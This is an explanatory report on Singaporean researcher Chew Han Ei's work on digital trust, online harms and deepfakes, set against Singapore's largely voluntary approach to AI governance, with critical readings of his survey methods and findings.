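# Chew Han Ei on AI governance, public trust and Singapore's approach

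## Chew Han Ei's career and his view of how Singapore governs AI

Chew Han Ei is a Singaporean policy researcher who studies why people trust digital systems, including AI, and how people are harmed online. He publishes mainly working papers, usually with co-authors, and newspaper commentaries, many of which he writes alone. His work on AI is about AI governance, which covers the laws, voluntary frameworks, tests and institutions that steer how people build and use the technology. His central concept is digital trust, which is people's expectation that digital technologies and the organisations behind them will protect their interests and meet society's expectations. Online harms are online content or conduct that injures people, from harassment to non-consensual sexual images. Some involve deepfakes, which are realistic images, videos or recordings of a person made or altered with AI.

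### From mobile phones to AI

Chew took his doctorate in media and information studies at Michigan State University. In much of his early research, he worked with P. Vigneswara Ilavarasan and Mark Levy to study whether mobile phones helped women who ran very small businesses, mostly in India. The publication list kept by the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, part of the National University of Singapore (NUS), includes a 2011 paper with "limited impact" in its title and later papers that tie the benefit of a phone to its owner's motivation. Years later, he returned to the idea that a technology's benefits depend on who has it when he wrote about AI.

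He also worked on reports for UNESCO, the United Nations' education and culture agency. The best known is *I'd Blush If I Could* (2019), which he wrote with Mark West and Rebecca Kraut. The title is a reply that Apple's assistant Siri used to give to a sexist slur. The report is mainly about the shortage of women with digital skills, and it uses voice assistants as an example of what happens when mostly male teams design a product. Companies gave the assistants female voices by default and scripted coy or apologetic answers to abuse. West, Kraut and Chew argued that this teaches users to see women as obliging helpers who put up with mistreatment, and they urged companies to drop the female default and script replies that discourage insults. At the time, the effect of voice assistants on people's views of women was a concern that remained largely unmeasured. According to the Quello Center's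 *Measuring Digital Trust*, the notice for a lecture Chew gave at Michigan State in 2025 as a visiting fellow, the report was among the first international publications to highlight the problem.

Chew's work on trust and online harms comes from his years at the Institute of Policy Studies (IPS), where he headed the Governance and Economy cluster. IPS is a think-tank founded in 1988 and is part of the Lee Kuan Yew School, which belongs to a national university. It runs surveys, conferences and closed-door discussions on public policy. It also publishes work in progress in its own series of working papers, which express their authors' views, not the institute's.

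Chew still signed an article as an IPS senior research fellow in April 2026, but by May the school's profile listed him as Associate Director (Impact) at Singapore Management University (SMU), with an adjunct senior research fellowship at IPS. An undated speaker's biography, QS's *Dr Chew Han Ei*, places him in SMU's Office of Impact, where the work concerns how universities measure and strengthen the effect of their research on society and policy. He also sits on the steering committee of Singapore's Digital for Life Fund and on the board of SG Her Empowerment, a non-profit that promotes gender equality and supports people affected by online harms.

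The government whose policies Chew studies has funded some of his research. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information paid for the survey behind *Online Harms in Singapore* (2025), which he wrote with Carol Soon of the NUS communications department, his most frequent co-author on digital policy, and Harkiran Kaur, a research assistant at IPS. The researchers asked Singaporeans, among other things, what they thought of existing laws, so the ministry was paying for opinions on its own field of policy. That is a reason to examine which questions were included and which were left out, but it is not evidence that the ministry shaped the answers. The paper is not especially flattering to the state. Chew, Soon and Kaur write that Singapore has no clear legal or shared definition of online harms, and that users often struggle to get meaningful recourse. One of the study's collaborators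 also came from SG Her Empowerment, and the influence of that link, if any, would presumably be towards more protection for victims.

### How Singapore governs AI

Singapore has no general AI law. It relies on existing laws against common consumer and social harms and adds voluntary guidelines, as Harjani (2025) explains in *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?*. The European Union, by contrast, passed a single act in 2024 that focuses on high-risk uses, and China has issued a series of narrower rules, such as one requiring labels on AI-generated content.

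The oldest of the guidelines is the Model AI Governance Framework of 2019, written for companies that deploy AI. A company that follows it decides who in the firm is responsible for an AI system, how much a human should be involved in a given decision, how to manage the data and the model, and what to tell customers. In May 2024 the government added a companion document for generative AI, which produces text, images or video.

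AI Verify, launched in 2022, is a testing toolkit that companies can use to assess an AI system against 11 principles, including transparency, safety, security and fairness. Its software runs technical tests for fairness, explainability and robustness, which are suited to such testing. In February 2025 Singapore added a Global AI Assurance Pilot to work out good practice for testing generative AI applications. AI Verify is also voluntary, so a firm that would do badly on the tests can choose not to take them.

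Besides the guidelines, Singapore has national AI strategies, which are mostly about economic growth. The first dates from 2019 and the second from 2023, with a further update in May 2026. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, called the update a "double-click" rather than a reboot when Siew interviewed her for *Moving fast with AI* (2026). It centres on the National AI Missions, which Prime Minister Lawrence Wong had announced in the 2026 budget. The missions aim to spread AI through advanced manufacturing, financial services, connectivity and healthcare, which together make up over 40% of the economy, according to Teo's (2026) *Opening Address* at the SCS Tech3 Forum. Wong chairs the National AI Council that oversees the missions, as Teo (2026) said in her *Opening Address* at ATxSummit 2026. The ministry's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* lists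 ten priorities, one of which covers both the missions and the wider adoption of AI across industry. In the *NAIS update*, the government also warns of "K-shaped outcomes", in which a small group of firms, workers and countries pulls away from the rest.

Smart Nation 2.0, from 2024, is broader than any of these. It is the second version of Singapore's plan for digital life as a whole, and Chew pays more attention to it than to the others.

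Some of Singapore's digital rules are mandatory, however. Companies must obey the Personal Data Protection Act, and a code requiring age checks and safety controls in app stores took effect in the first half of 2025. Lim wrote in *Rules in Action* that the country's digital rulebook moved in that period from designing principles to "proving they work". More recently, the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act let victims seek compensation and created a commission that takes reports from users, according to the Tech for Good Institute's *Online Harms, Part I*. The state legislates where it can identify a particular harm, but it has preferred to issue guidance for AI as such.

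That preference came under strain in the autumn of 2026, largely because of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little or no supervision. At home, the government responded with studies, trials and reviews, which were still some way short of legislation. In September Teo said that AI might eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's, with layers of safeguards and standards that give people the confidence to use it (Lee, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*, 2026). Ten days later CNA reported that the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, had called for common rules, testing standards and perhaps a new international institution (*Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, 2026). In October Teo went further on domestic policy, saying that the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, though nobody had yet reported an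 attack by an unsupervised agent on a government agency (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026). The next day a senior minister of state, Tan Kiat How, described trials of agents inside government and a review of the existing frameworks (CNA, *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*, 2026). In November his colleague Jasmin Lau told Parliament that officials were working with industry, regulators and foreign partners on safeguards and standards for agents (AsiaOne, *Who answers for AI agents?*, 2026).

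### Chew's reading

Chew's fullest description of this system is a few paragraphs in a paper on AI literacy. In *Unified AI Literacy Framework for Singapore*, Chew, Soon and Kaur (2026) write that policymakers seek to maximise gains while minimising risks, using a toolkit of frameworks, evaluation tools and investment in research. They take the idea of the toolkit from an earlier paper by Soon and a colleague. Their description is accurate but incomplete, and close to how the government would describe itself. They do not discuss whether the tools work, or what happens when maximising gains conflicts with minimising risks.

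They see Smart Nation 2.0 as a change in what counts as success, from whether people have the technology to how they deal with it. On their account, the first Smart Nation programme was about building digital infrastructure and getting people to use it, while the second is about trust, inclusive growth and community. This reading suits Chew's own research agenda, but the official record is more mixed than it suggests. The government has added trust to its aims without giving up adoption. The 2026 budget put adoption back at the centre, and in July Teo told Siew that the government wanted "more widespread AI adoption" at this stage.

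Chew discusses Singapore and Malaysia in *AI's Real Inequality Risk*, an article he wrote alone for the Tech for Good Institute in April 2026. He mentions Singapore's National AI Missions and the accompanying schemes for firms and workers, then turns to Malaysia's proposed AI Governance Bill, which would cover the whole life of an AI system and divide responsibility between the company that develops it and the company that deploys it. Without ranking the two approaches, he writes that both recognise that governance has to deal with robustness, fairness and accountability at the same time.

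This comparison is generous to Singapore, because the Malaysian bill would regulate AI, while the missions are a plan to use more of it. The Model Framework or AI Verify would have been a more natural counterpart to the bill, but he brings in neither. His main interest is in whether people understand the safeguards. Regulation can force companies to be transparent and give people a formal route to a remedy, but in his view "safeguards must be legible", because people will not rely on a protection they cannot understand, however well designed it is. This follows from his model of digital trust, in which safeguards and the user's own skills both count. The need for legibility applies to a statute as much as to a voluntary code, so it cannot settle which of them a country should have.

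The paper that does most to explain why a country like Singapore might be wary of going its own way is older and hardly concerns AI. Soon, Mak and Chew (2023), in *Digital Sovereignty*, reviewed about 350 sources and interviewed four experts on the efforts of states to gain control over the internet with national tools in place of international cooperation. They found four main motives:

- keeping out foreign interference carried on by digital means;
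- depending less on foreign technology;
- strengthening domestic industry;
- taking back control of data from a few large firms and countries.

The usual instruments are cybersecurity strategies, privacy laws and data localisation, which requires companies to store data inside the country. If enough governments adopt them, the authors warn, the internet will split into a "splinternet" of national or regional networks that cannot work with one another. A large country might manage under those conditions, but Singapore depends on being a hub, and they expect fragmentation to hurt its economy, connections and cybersecurity.

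They therefore advise Singapore to press its partners in ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, to bring their data protection laws closer together, coordinate against cybercrime and build up the region's cyber defences. At home they see weaknesses in cybersecurity, data sharing, how carefully people and firms treat personal data, and the number of women in technical fields. Soon, Chew and Mak repeated the regional argument in a 2024 commentary for CNA, the Singaporean broadcaster, prompted by the American law against TikTok. The evidence has limits. Singapore's good marks come partly from international indices, including one by the software company Salesforce, which has an interest in data crossing borders freely, and one of the four interviewees runs an internet industry association. The strategic argument does not depend on the indices, though, because a small state that writes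 unusual rules alone risks cutting itself off, and it can avoid that risk by getting others to agree on common rules. Balakrishnan's proposal at the UN fits the same logic.

In his commentaries Chew writes more about users than about states. *If we don't shape the internet, others will*, which CNA published in February 2025, argues that neither platforms nor legislation can fix online harms alone. Chew cites a report by the regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which found that many user complaints go unanswered for too long. He says legislation "will always lag behind" the threats, since harmful content went from text and images to video and then to deepfakes within a few years. He therefore wants users to do their part by reporting abuse, staying out of pile-ons, supporting the people under attack and choosing what they watch. He mentions that he left X and spent half an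 hour turning off autoplay on his own devices.

Chew asks for stronger moderation and "agile legislation" in the same piece, so he does not treat good manners as a substitute for law. He compares the decay of online conversation to the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because each gains by taking a little more. Individuals do not benefit from holding back in such cases, and the standard remedies are rules enforced by a state or by the users acting together. This is a weakness in his argument, because the comparison supports regulation more than it supports turning off autoplay.

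### Are voluntary rules enough?

Manoj Harjani, a research fellow at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, has published mildly worded doubts about the country's approach. He writes that, given the risks of some AI applications, it is unclear whether existing law and voluntary guidelines will be enough. His most concrete worry is deliberate attack, such as someone fooling a face-recognition lock or a driverless car. Most discussion of AI governance deals instead with unintended harm, such as bias introduced through design or training. Deliberate attacks are hard to detect, defences against them are immature, and every new deployment adds a target. He doubts that Singapore can stay "pretty relaxed", the phrase a Bloomberg journalist had used at Davos in January 2025.

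Gan Kim Yong, the deputy prime minister, replied on the same stage. He said Singapore has "an elaborate code of conduct" for ethical AI and regulates with a very light touch so that it can adjust as the technology changes. This argument has some merit. A detailed statute from 2019 would have had few provisions on chatbots and no useful ones on agents, whereas the government could add a generative AI companion to its framework without passing a law. Existing statutes also still apply when an AI system causes harm.

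Gan's answer deals with how fast rules can change, but the doubt is about who has to follow them. A careless company loses nothing by ignoring the Model Framework and the tests. Binding rules can also be flexible. For instance, a short law could set duties and leave the technical standards to a regulator, who can revise them. Harjani does not ask for a copy of the European act, and one of his suggestions is to extend existing cybersecurity rules to AI systems. The ministers' statements of autumn 2026 suggest that the government has moved some way towards his view, at least for high-risk uses.

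Chew has not taken a side on whether Singapore should have a general AI law, but his findings give some support for one. One factor he links to trust is redressability, which is whether a person harmed by a digital system can complain and get a correction or a remedy. A voluntary framework is weakest on this factor, because a company that disregards it owes the injured person nothing under it. His account of trust is therefore a reason to want enforceable remedies for AI decisions, though he has not drawn that conclusion himself.

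Chew has written next to nothing on catastrophic risk from AI or on alignment, the problem of making advanced models reliably do what people intend. The school's list of his papers and commentaries, which runs to late 2025, contains no title on either, and his 2026 work deals with trust, literacy and inequality. The April article appears to be his latest commentary on AI; the piece he wrote with Mark Chong, featured on his Times Higher Education page, is about students doing community service. His focus was long similar to the government's. Harjani noted in 2025 that the government had "assiduously avoided" the debate over superintelligence and kept to what it could deal with at the time. Ministers have since begun to talk about autonomous systems and international safeguards, but Chew has yet to publish on either.

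## How Chew explains and measures digital trust

Chew's account of trust began as a literature review. In *Digital Trust and Why It Matters*, Chew, Tan and Soon (2023) drew on about 223 sources and interviewed four professors who study media or government. They found no agreed definition of digital trust, and found that consultants and companies had written more about it than academics had. The definition Chew has used since comes from a 2022 World Economic Forum report. The Forum prepared the report with Accenture, KPMG and PwC for companies that want people to trust them.

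### Two kinds of trust

The review divides digital trust into mechanical trust, which rests on qualities of the system such as security and reliability, and relational trust, which rests on the user's own traits and relationships. Someone who pays a bill with a phone app relies on it to send the money and protect her data, but her choice to use it may also depend on how confident she is with phones and whether her friends use it. The distinction is not always clear, since trust in a company, for instance, seems to involve both.

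Chew and his co-authors list ten dimensions of mechanical trust. The four they treat as core are cybersecurity, safety (preventing emotional, physical or psychological harm), privacy and transparency. They group transparency with accountability and auditability (whether outsiders can check what an organisation has done). Three more concern how well a service works: usability, reliability and the quality of its information. The last three, which they call "emerging", are interoperability (whether systems can exchange data), fairness and redressability. They found these three only in the Forum's framework.

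On the relational side, the four experts mentioned digital literacy more consistently than any other driver of trust. Trust also depends on experience and on a person's general readiness to trust others, which one study found to be lower in Singapore than in South Korea or Taiwan. People also trust those they know well, those who resemble them and those who reply promptly. But more skill does not always bring more trust, because skilled users spend more time online and run into more risks. One early study found that trust grew with experience at first, then fell as people learned about the threats.

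The authors argue that trust is both a cause and an effect of using e-government, meaning public services and information delivered online. People need some trust in the government before they will file a form on its website. If the service works well, they trust the government more and use the site again. However, one study in the review found that using e-government strengthened trust only among people who already trusted the government, not among those who were neutral or distrustful.

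To assess Singapore, Chew and colleagues relied heavily on a 2021 Tufts University scorecard of 42 countries. Singapore came fourth for behaviour, which covers how much people use digital services, and 38th for attitudes, which covers how far they trust the providers. It scored well on security and accountability and worse on privacy. Chew and colleagues seem to have swapped the descriptions of the other two categories, "environment" (12th) and "experience" (fourth), but this does not affect the findings on security and privacy. They concluded that Singapore needed stronger privacy protection and more transparency in e-government.

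They also matched the country's laws and schemes to the ten dimensions and wrote that Singapore was "checking all the boxes" for the core ones. This shows that a policy exists for each core dimension, but it doesn't show whether the policies work. Fairness was the obvious gap, which the authors partly excused because people disagree about what is fair.

### The scam on OCBC Bank's customers

In December 2021, scammers sent text messages that appeared to come from OCBC, a large Singaporean bank, and linked to fake websites. Customers who entered their log-in details and one-time PINs on these sites gave the scammers control of their accounts. The review dates the scam to 2022 and reports losses of at least S$8.5 million for 469 victims. *Where to park my bicycle* (Chew, Soon and Tan, 2023) puts the loss at S$13.7 million.

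Both figures come from the same scam, counted at different times. The lower one covers victims who had gone to the police by 30 December 2021 (OCBC, 2022). More came forward in January, and the bank also contacted customers who did not know that scammers had robbed them. The final total was 790 victims and S$13.7 million.

The scam seems partly a failure of digital literacy, because the victims gave away their own credentials, but the bank's systems also failed. Finextra reported that an independent firm had found weaknesses in OCBC's controls before and after transactions, its management of the incident and its handling of complaints. In Chew's framework, the transaction controls fall under cybersecurity, the slow response under reliability and the complaints under redressability. Calls to the bank's contact centre rose by more than 40% over the worst week, and OCBC admitted that its poor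 response might have made some losses harder to limit.

OCBC repaid every victim in full by the end of January 2022 but called this a one-off gesture of goodwill, so later victims of similar scams gained no right to a refund. Euromoney's *OCBC goodwill gesture raises scam compensation question* took the view that a bank is not at fault when a customer is duped, and noted that the industry was trying to work out whether OCBC had set a precedent. The regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, then made the bank hold about S$330 million in additional capital. Bloomberg's *MAS Slaps Extra Capital Requirement on OCBC Over SMS Scam* explains that this came from multiplying the bank's risk-weighted assets for operational risk by 1.3. Holding this buffer was a cost to the bank, but the requirement was neither a fine nor compensation.

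It is harder to say whether the refunds restored trust. Chew, Soon and Tan thought the refunds came too late, after "the damage was done", but their evidence of the damage is thin. *Rebuilding digital trust*, which Chew and Soon wrote in March 2022, said that some seniors had reportedly cancelled their internet banking accounts. The 2023 review cites that article for a much more drastic claim, that "many senior citizens" terminated their bank accounts. A survey of OCBC customers before and after the refunds would have directly tested how redress affects trust.

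### From a concept to a survey

In *To stop the erosion of digital trust, measure it* (November 2023), Chew proposed measuring trust by recording the qualities of the system, the traits of the user, and the outcome. The outcome would include perceptions, such as satisfaction and confidence, and behaviour, such as whether people adopt a service and keep using it. He called the framework a work in progress that still needed testing. William Dutton, one of the experts interviewed for the review, had advised against asking people whether they trust the internet, because answers to such broad questions often do not apply to concrete situations. He preferred separate questions about privacy, accuracy and security.

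The World Economic Forum's *Measuring Digital Trust* (2023), written for the leaders of organisations, appeared a month before Chew's article. Many of its measures track what an organisation does. Its cybersecurity measures, for example, include targets for how quickly an organisation should restore its systems after an incident and how much recent data it can accept losing. A public survey can only measure what people believe about such things. Chew chose a survey, and by his 2025 lecture at the Quello Center he had early findings from a pilot study in Singapore.

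IPS Working Paper No. 72, *Measuring Digital Trust: An Empirical Framework for Institutional Trust*, reported the main results in February 2026. It studies institutional trust, meaning the public's trust in institutions' ability to govern and manage digital systems. In 2023 Chew and his co-authors had classed trust in institutions as a form of relational trust, but this paper treats it as the outcome that the other factors should predict.

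Chew summarised the findings two months later in his article on AI and inequality. People's views on five dimensions (cybersecurity, fairness, transparency, reliability and redressability) together accounted for nearly half of the variation in institutional trust. He describes the research as national-level but gives no sample size, question wording or coefficients, so readers cannot tell whether, for example, fairness matters more than redress, which a government with a limited budget would want to know.

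"Variation accounted for" is a measure of how much better one can guess people's answers. Suppose respondents rate their trust on a ten-point scale and typically differ from the average by two points. Someone who guessed the average for everybody would typically miss by two points. Someone who also knew each person's views on the five dimensions could make a better guess. In an ordinary regression, the share of variation accounted for is:

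R² = 1 − (sum of squared misses using the five dimensions ÷ sum of squared misses using the average)

If this share is nearly half, the typical miss falls from two points to a little over 1.4, because the formula uses squared distances. The improvement is substantial but still leaves a lot of guesswork. A share of nearly half does not mean that the five dimensions produce half of a person's trust, or that they explain the trust of half the population.

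The result may also look stronger than it is because the questions are so similar. Saying that digital systems are secure, fair and reliable is close to saying that the institutions behind them are competent. People who tend to give favourable answers will also do so throughout, and that alone would produce some of the association.

Several dimensions from 2023 are missing from the five:

| Dimension | Place in the 2023 review | In the Forum's 2022 framework | Among the five in 2026 |
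|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Core | Yes | Yes |
| Safety | Core | Yes | No |
| Privacy | Core | Yes | No |
| Transparency | Core | Yes | Yes |
| Auditability | Core, grouped with transparency | Yes | No |
| Usability | How well the service works | No | No |
| Reliability | How well the service works | No | Yes |
| Information quality | How well the service works | No | No |
| Interoperability | Emerging | Yes | No |
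| Fairness | Emerging | Yes | Yes |
| Redressability | Emerging | Yes | Yes |

Chew does not explain the omissions. The researchers may have left some dimensions out of the questionnaire, or asked about them and found that they added little once the others were in the model. Privacy in particular could be missing because it largely overlaps with cybersecurity and transparency. Chew's 2026 description of cybersecurity includes protecting data against misuse, and his description of transparency includes clarity about how systems process data.

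Singaporeans do care about privacy. The 2023 review identified it as one of the country's weak points, and *A Survey on Digital Trust* (2025), an analysis of 86 sources, describes data protection and privacy as critical to how people think about digital trust. The prominence of fairness and redressability is more surprising, since these had the least research behind them in 2023. If the finding holds up, it is probably the survey's most useful contribution, because fairness was also the gap in Chew's own map of Singapore's policies.

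Chew reports that digital literacy was the strongest predictor of "relational trust" among the individual traits. This wording is awkward because the framework already counts literacy as part of relational trust. He then says more clearly that people with more confidence in their digital skills were more likely to express institutional trust, even after controlling for their views on cybersecurity, fairness and transparency. Literacy here means how confident people say they are. Nobody appears to have tested their skills, and confident people may simply be more trusting.

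### Trust capacity and the two-speed economy

Chew builds an economic argument on these results. In 2026 he introduced the term "trust capacity" for the combination of credible safeguards and users who can understand and use them. He reasons that people and firms adopt AI only if they believe it is secure, fair, reliable and open to correction. That belief depends on the safeguards and on their own literacy, both of which are unevenly spread. He therefore expects digitally fluent people and firms to adopt AI and benefit from it while the rest hold back, which he calls a two-speed AI economy. He concludes that governments should treat trust capacity as economic infrastructure, not as a matter of reputation.

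Chew's argument is weakest where it moves from trust to adoption. The reported results concern institutional trust, and he gives no figures on whether people who trusted more also used more AI. The scorecard in his own review suggests otherwise, at least for digital services in general, since Singapore was near the top for use and near the bottom for trust. People often use systems they distrust because the service is convenient, their employer requires it or the alternative has closed. Low trust might still slow the adoption of AI where people have a real choice, such as whether to let an automated adviser manage their savings. People without a choice will use the system even if they distrust it, and they need protection from its mistakes.

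The working paper's abstract describes dimensions "associated with" institutional trust, but in the article Chew concludes that trust is "responsive to governance architecture", which suggests that better safeguards would raise it. Differences between respondents cannot establish that safeguards have this effect. People who see a good complaints channel may come to trust the institution, but people who already trust an institution may also assume that its complaints channel works. The 2023 review gives a reason to expect both, since it describes trust and use as reinforcing each other.

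Gregory Porumbescu, a public administration scholar interviewed for the review, said he had seen no convincing evidence from studies that follow people over a few years that transparency increases trust in government. He added that people respond more negatively as the information becomes more detailed. A government that published more about its algorithms because of the survey might be doing the right thing and still lose some trust.

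Following the same people over time would help, particularly if an institution changed its safeguards between two rounds of questions. Experiments could isolate the effect of a single change. *Trust experiments measuring trust in AI as actions*, by researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, uses economic games and invented scenarios to study what raises or reduces trust in AI.

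### Does the finding apply to AI?

The survey covered digital systems in general, and Chew extends it to AI. This is reasonable for some uses. A person refused a loan by an algorithm will want a fair decision, an explanation and a way to appeal, much as she would with any other automated system. The extension is less convincing for chatbots, which can be secure and reliably available but still give wrong answers. Information quality is central for chatbots, but the five dimensions leave it out, although the 2023 review included it. Researchers who study trust in AI have also built separate measures for it. *Human and AI Trust* (2025) describes a six-stage process for developing and validating a questionnaire for one use, AI systems that support medical decisions.

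The closest Singaporean comparison is a survey by the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS). In *Navigating Public Opinion on AI in Singapore*, Trajano, Seet and colleagues (2025) analysed answers collected online from 1,014 adult residents in May 2024. When asked whether AI can be ethically trusted, 38.1% were neutral and 37.5% somewhat agreed. About 65% agreed that AI will be used for good and 51% that it will be used to cause harm, which means many people must have agreed with both.

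People who used AI more often, or knew more about it, trusted it more. As with Chew's finding on literacy, the direction of cause is unclear, because people who distrust AI have a reason to avoid it. Better-educated respondents were more likely to recognise AI's benefits, but education was also the strongest predictor of recognising its potential for harm. Knowledge may therefore make people more discerning, which is better than making them more trusting. The sample came from an online panel, which probably under-represents the people Chew worries about most. Even so, 28.8% of respondents said they had never used AI, though some may have used it without noticing.

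*Ethical Engagement and Public Support for AI Governance in Singapore* (Cayabyab and Trajano, 2026) is a newer analysis of the same 2024 answers, so it cannot show how opinion has changed since. It mainly finds that people who say they reflect on right and wrong in daily life use AI more and also support regulating it more. Older respondents used AI less and favoured regulation more strongly. They may want better safeguards before lessons in using AI, and that would be evidence for the half of trust capacity that institutions control.

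High public trust in a government can also coexist with doubts about its ability to govern new technology such as AI. In *77% of S'poreans trust government to do what is right*, Ang (2024) reported a survey by the public relations firm Edelman in which half of Singaporeans thought regulators lacked an adequate understanding of emerging technologies.

### Trust that a system deserves

More trust is harmful when the system is bad. The OCBC victims trusted a text message too much, and a campaign to raise confidence in digital banking would not have helped them. In October 2023, Blackbox Research (2023) found that 43% of Singaporeans were taking no steps to protect themselves online, and called this risky if their high trust in institutions proved misplaced. The 2023 review contains a similar warning that seals of approval, guarantees and privacy statements can make a website seem trustworthy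 whether or not it is.

Chew argues for calibrated trust, which means trusting a system as much as it deserves. He writes that users who understand a system's limits, recognise bias and know how to seek redress are better placed to judge it, while others may swing between "misplaced confidence and categorical distrust". Calibrated trust is a better goal than high trust, and it makes literacy valuable even when literate people decide not to use a system.

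Chew's measurements do not yet match the goal, because a survey of how much people trust institutions cannot show whether that trust is deserved. If literate people are well calibrated, they should trust good systems more than other people do and bad systems less. The finding that they trust institutions more overall could equally reflect sound judgment of institutions that deserve it or overconfidence. These explanations are harder to separate because literacy is self-reported. Trajano and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who thought themselves less vulnerable to false content felt less need to check it. Conversely, *AI misinformation and critical evaluation skills* (Koh, 2026) covers a July 2026 poll in which three in five Singaporean professionals, managers, executives and technicians were not confident of identifying AI-generated misinformation. This would count as low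 literacy on Chew's measure, but many of them may be judging their abilities correctly, given how convincing such material has become.

Testing whether trust is calibrated would require facts about the systems as well as people's opinions of them. Researchers could show people several services with known error rates, security records and complaint handling, and see whether they trusted the better-performing ones more. The Forum's organisational measures could supply some of those facts, and Chew's 2023 framework already allows for them alongside survey questions.

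## Deepfakes and online harms: survey evidence and legal remedies

Redress, one of the five factors Chew linked to institutional trust, matters most to people who have already been harmed. His main research on them is *Online Harms in Singapore*, a ministry-funded working paper he wrote with Soon and Kaur. Between June and October 2024, Chew and colleagues reviewed 42 sets of rules, half of them laws and codes from nine jurisdictions and half the guidelines of social media, messaging and dating platforms. They then held ten focus groups with 79 people, including young adults, parents, teachers and technology workers. Meanwhile, SG Her Empowerment interviewed 12 victims and eight people who support victims, such as lawyers and counsellors. In March 2025, the researchers asked 600 citizens and permanent residents to compare 16 harms in an online survey.

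### How the survey ranked the harms

People who rate harms one at a time tend to call nearly all of them serious, so the researchers used MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling), which makes respondents choose between harms. Each respondent saw 12 lists of four harms and picked the most and least severe on each. Every harm appeared three times per respondent and 1,800 times across the sample.

A harm's score is the number of times respondents picked it as most severe minus the number of times they picked it as least severe. Intimate images recorded without consent came first:

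801 − 223 = 578

Respondents picked this harm as neither in the other 776 appearances. The promotion of dangerous behaviour such as self-harm came second with 335, and targeted harassment came third with 292. The item that mentioned deepfakes came 13th with −291. Online statements that provoke disproportionate harm, such as a campaign to "cancel" someone, came last with −475 (221 − 696).

Every answer adds a point to one harm and takes a point from another, so the 16 scores sum to zero. Some would be negative even if respondents thought all 16 harms were terrible. A negative score therefore does not mean that people think a harm is minor.

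The researchers also used a statistical model to calculate "preference shares", which take account of which harms appeared together. The shares add up to 100, so an average harm gets 6.25. Intimate images recorded without consent got 10.8 and the deepfake item 4.0. These shares imply how often people would judge the first to be worse than the second:

10.8 ÷ (10.8 + 4.0) ≈ 0.73

The public preference is clear, but while deepfakes would come out better in about 73% of comparisons, they would come out worse in roughly one in four.

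The sample came from a commercial online panel, and the questionnaire was only in English. The researchers weighted the data by age because the panel had slightly too few older people, but this cannot make up for the absence of people who don't read English or don't join online panels.

### Why deepfakes came 13th

In the same paper, Chew, Soon and Kaur recommend that Singapore explicitly make deepfake pornography a crime, without requiring proof of intent or awareness of harm. This seems surprising given a ranking of 13th out of 16.

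The wording of the survey items explains much of this result. The deepfake item, which came 13th, was "Misuse of inauthentic material, e.g., malicious deepfakes without consent". It did not mention sex, so a respondent might have pictured a doctored speech or a fake celebrity advertisement. The top item was about "voyeuristic or intimate images" recorded without consent. A fake nude is not strictly a recording, but a respondent could easily have counted it there. Deepfake pornography could therefore fit either item, and the survey cannot show where people would have ranked it. A separate item on AI-made sexual images of real people would have settled this.

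The list also left out some of the worst uses of the technology. The researchers dropped child sexual abuse, violent or terrorist content, and vice and organised crime from the survey because the focus groups had already ranked them highest. This reason was strong for child abuse, which 67 of the 79 participants placed in their top three, but weaker for vice and organised crime, which only 24 placed there. About 20 would have done so if everyone had ranked the 12 cards at random. Scams had been excluded since the focus group stage because the researchers thought their prominence would skew the results. Survey respondents therefore did not compare AI-made child abuse images or deepfake scams with the other harms.

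Women ranked the deepfake item 11th and men 15th, which fits with women's greater exposure to sexual image abuse. But scores in this part of the ranking are close together (−243, −291 and −321 for the harms in 12th to 14th place), so a modest difference in opinion can move an item several places. Chew and colleagues report no significance test for the gap. They also see signs of "growing concerns" about generative AI in these differences, but a single survey cannot show that concerns are growing.

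The focus groups suggest another reason for the low ranking. One participant said false information and deepfakes had become so normal that they had lost some of their impact, because people now doubt what they see. Doubt protects people against deception, but it does much less for a woman whose classmates are passing around a fake nude of her, since the image can humiliate her even if everyone knows it is fake.

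The paper gives limited support to accounts of the research that say IPS found deepfakes to be a severe harm. Chew and colleagues write that respondents named deepfakes as severe in answer to an open-ended question, but they do not say how many did. The ranking indicates that Singaporeans consider non-consensual intimate images the worst of the 16 harms and the misuse of inauthentic material, taken as a whole, less severe than most. It does not measure how they see deepfake pornography.

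Respondents favoured legal remedies in general. 79.3% thought it very or extremely helpful for the law to hold perpetrators accountable, and 78.2% said the same of laws that adapt quickly to new harms. But they were not asked whether prosecutors should have to prove intent, so the case for a new offence has to rest on the injury to victims and on gaps in the law.

### Acting before the harm occurs

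Chew's newspaper commentaries focus more on prevention. In The Straits Times in January 2025, he argued that app stores should remove apps that make fake nudes. This is one of his more practical ideas, because such apps let people with no technical skill produce abusive images, and the few companies that control the main stores can block many would-be users before anyone is harmed. People could still use websites or run an open model on their own computers, but casual abuse would be harder. Singapore Law Watch's *When a deepfake image becomes real harm* similarly argues that platforms with such sophisticated systems for maximising engagement can hardly claim that removal is too difficult.

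In April 2025 Chew wrote for CNA that AI-generated child abuse material needs an international response. The working paper, published later that year, proposes that Singapore begin by seeking agreements on offences that countries already define in similar ways, such as scams, child abuse material and non-consensual sexual images. It cites an operation in early 2025 in which police from Singapore, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Malaysia and Thailand arrested more than 400 people over online child sexual exploitation.

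In June 2025, again for CNA, Chew argued that limiting access alone will not fix social media. The focus groups partly support this. A parent described children using private browsing to hide what they looked at, and a teacher said pupils sometimes got around parental controls. Chew, Soon and Kaur want platforms to build in safety features such as prompts that make users pause, stricter settings for young people and less promotion of harmful content. The public seems to want both approaches. In the survey, 72.3% rated extra protection for children, such as age checks, as very or extremely helpful, and 71.1% said the same of safety by design.

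### What the law now covers

A bill covering deepfakes was already before Parliament when the working paper came out in November 2025. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *First Reading of the Criminal Law (Miscellaneous Amendments) Bill* (2025) dates its introduction to 14 October, so the published paper cannot have prompted the bill.

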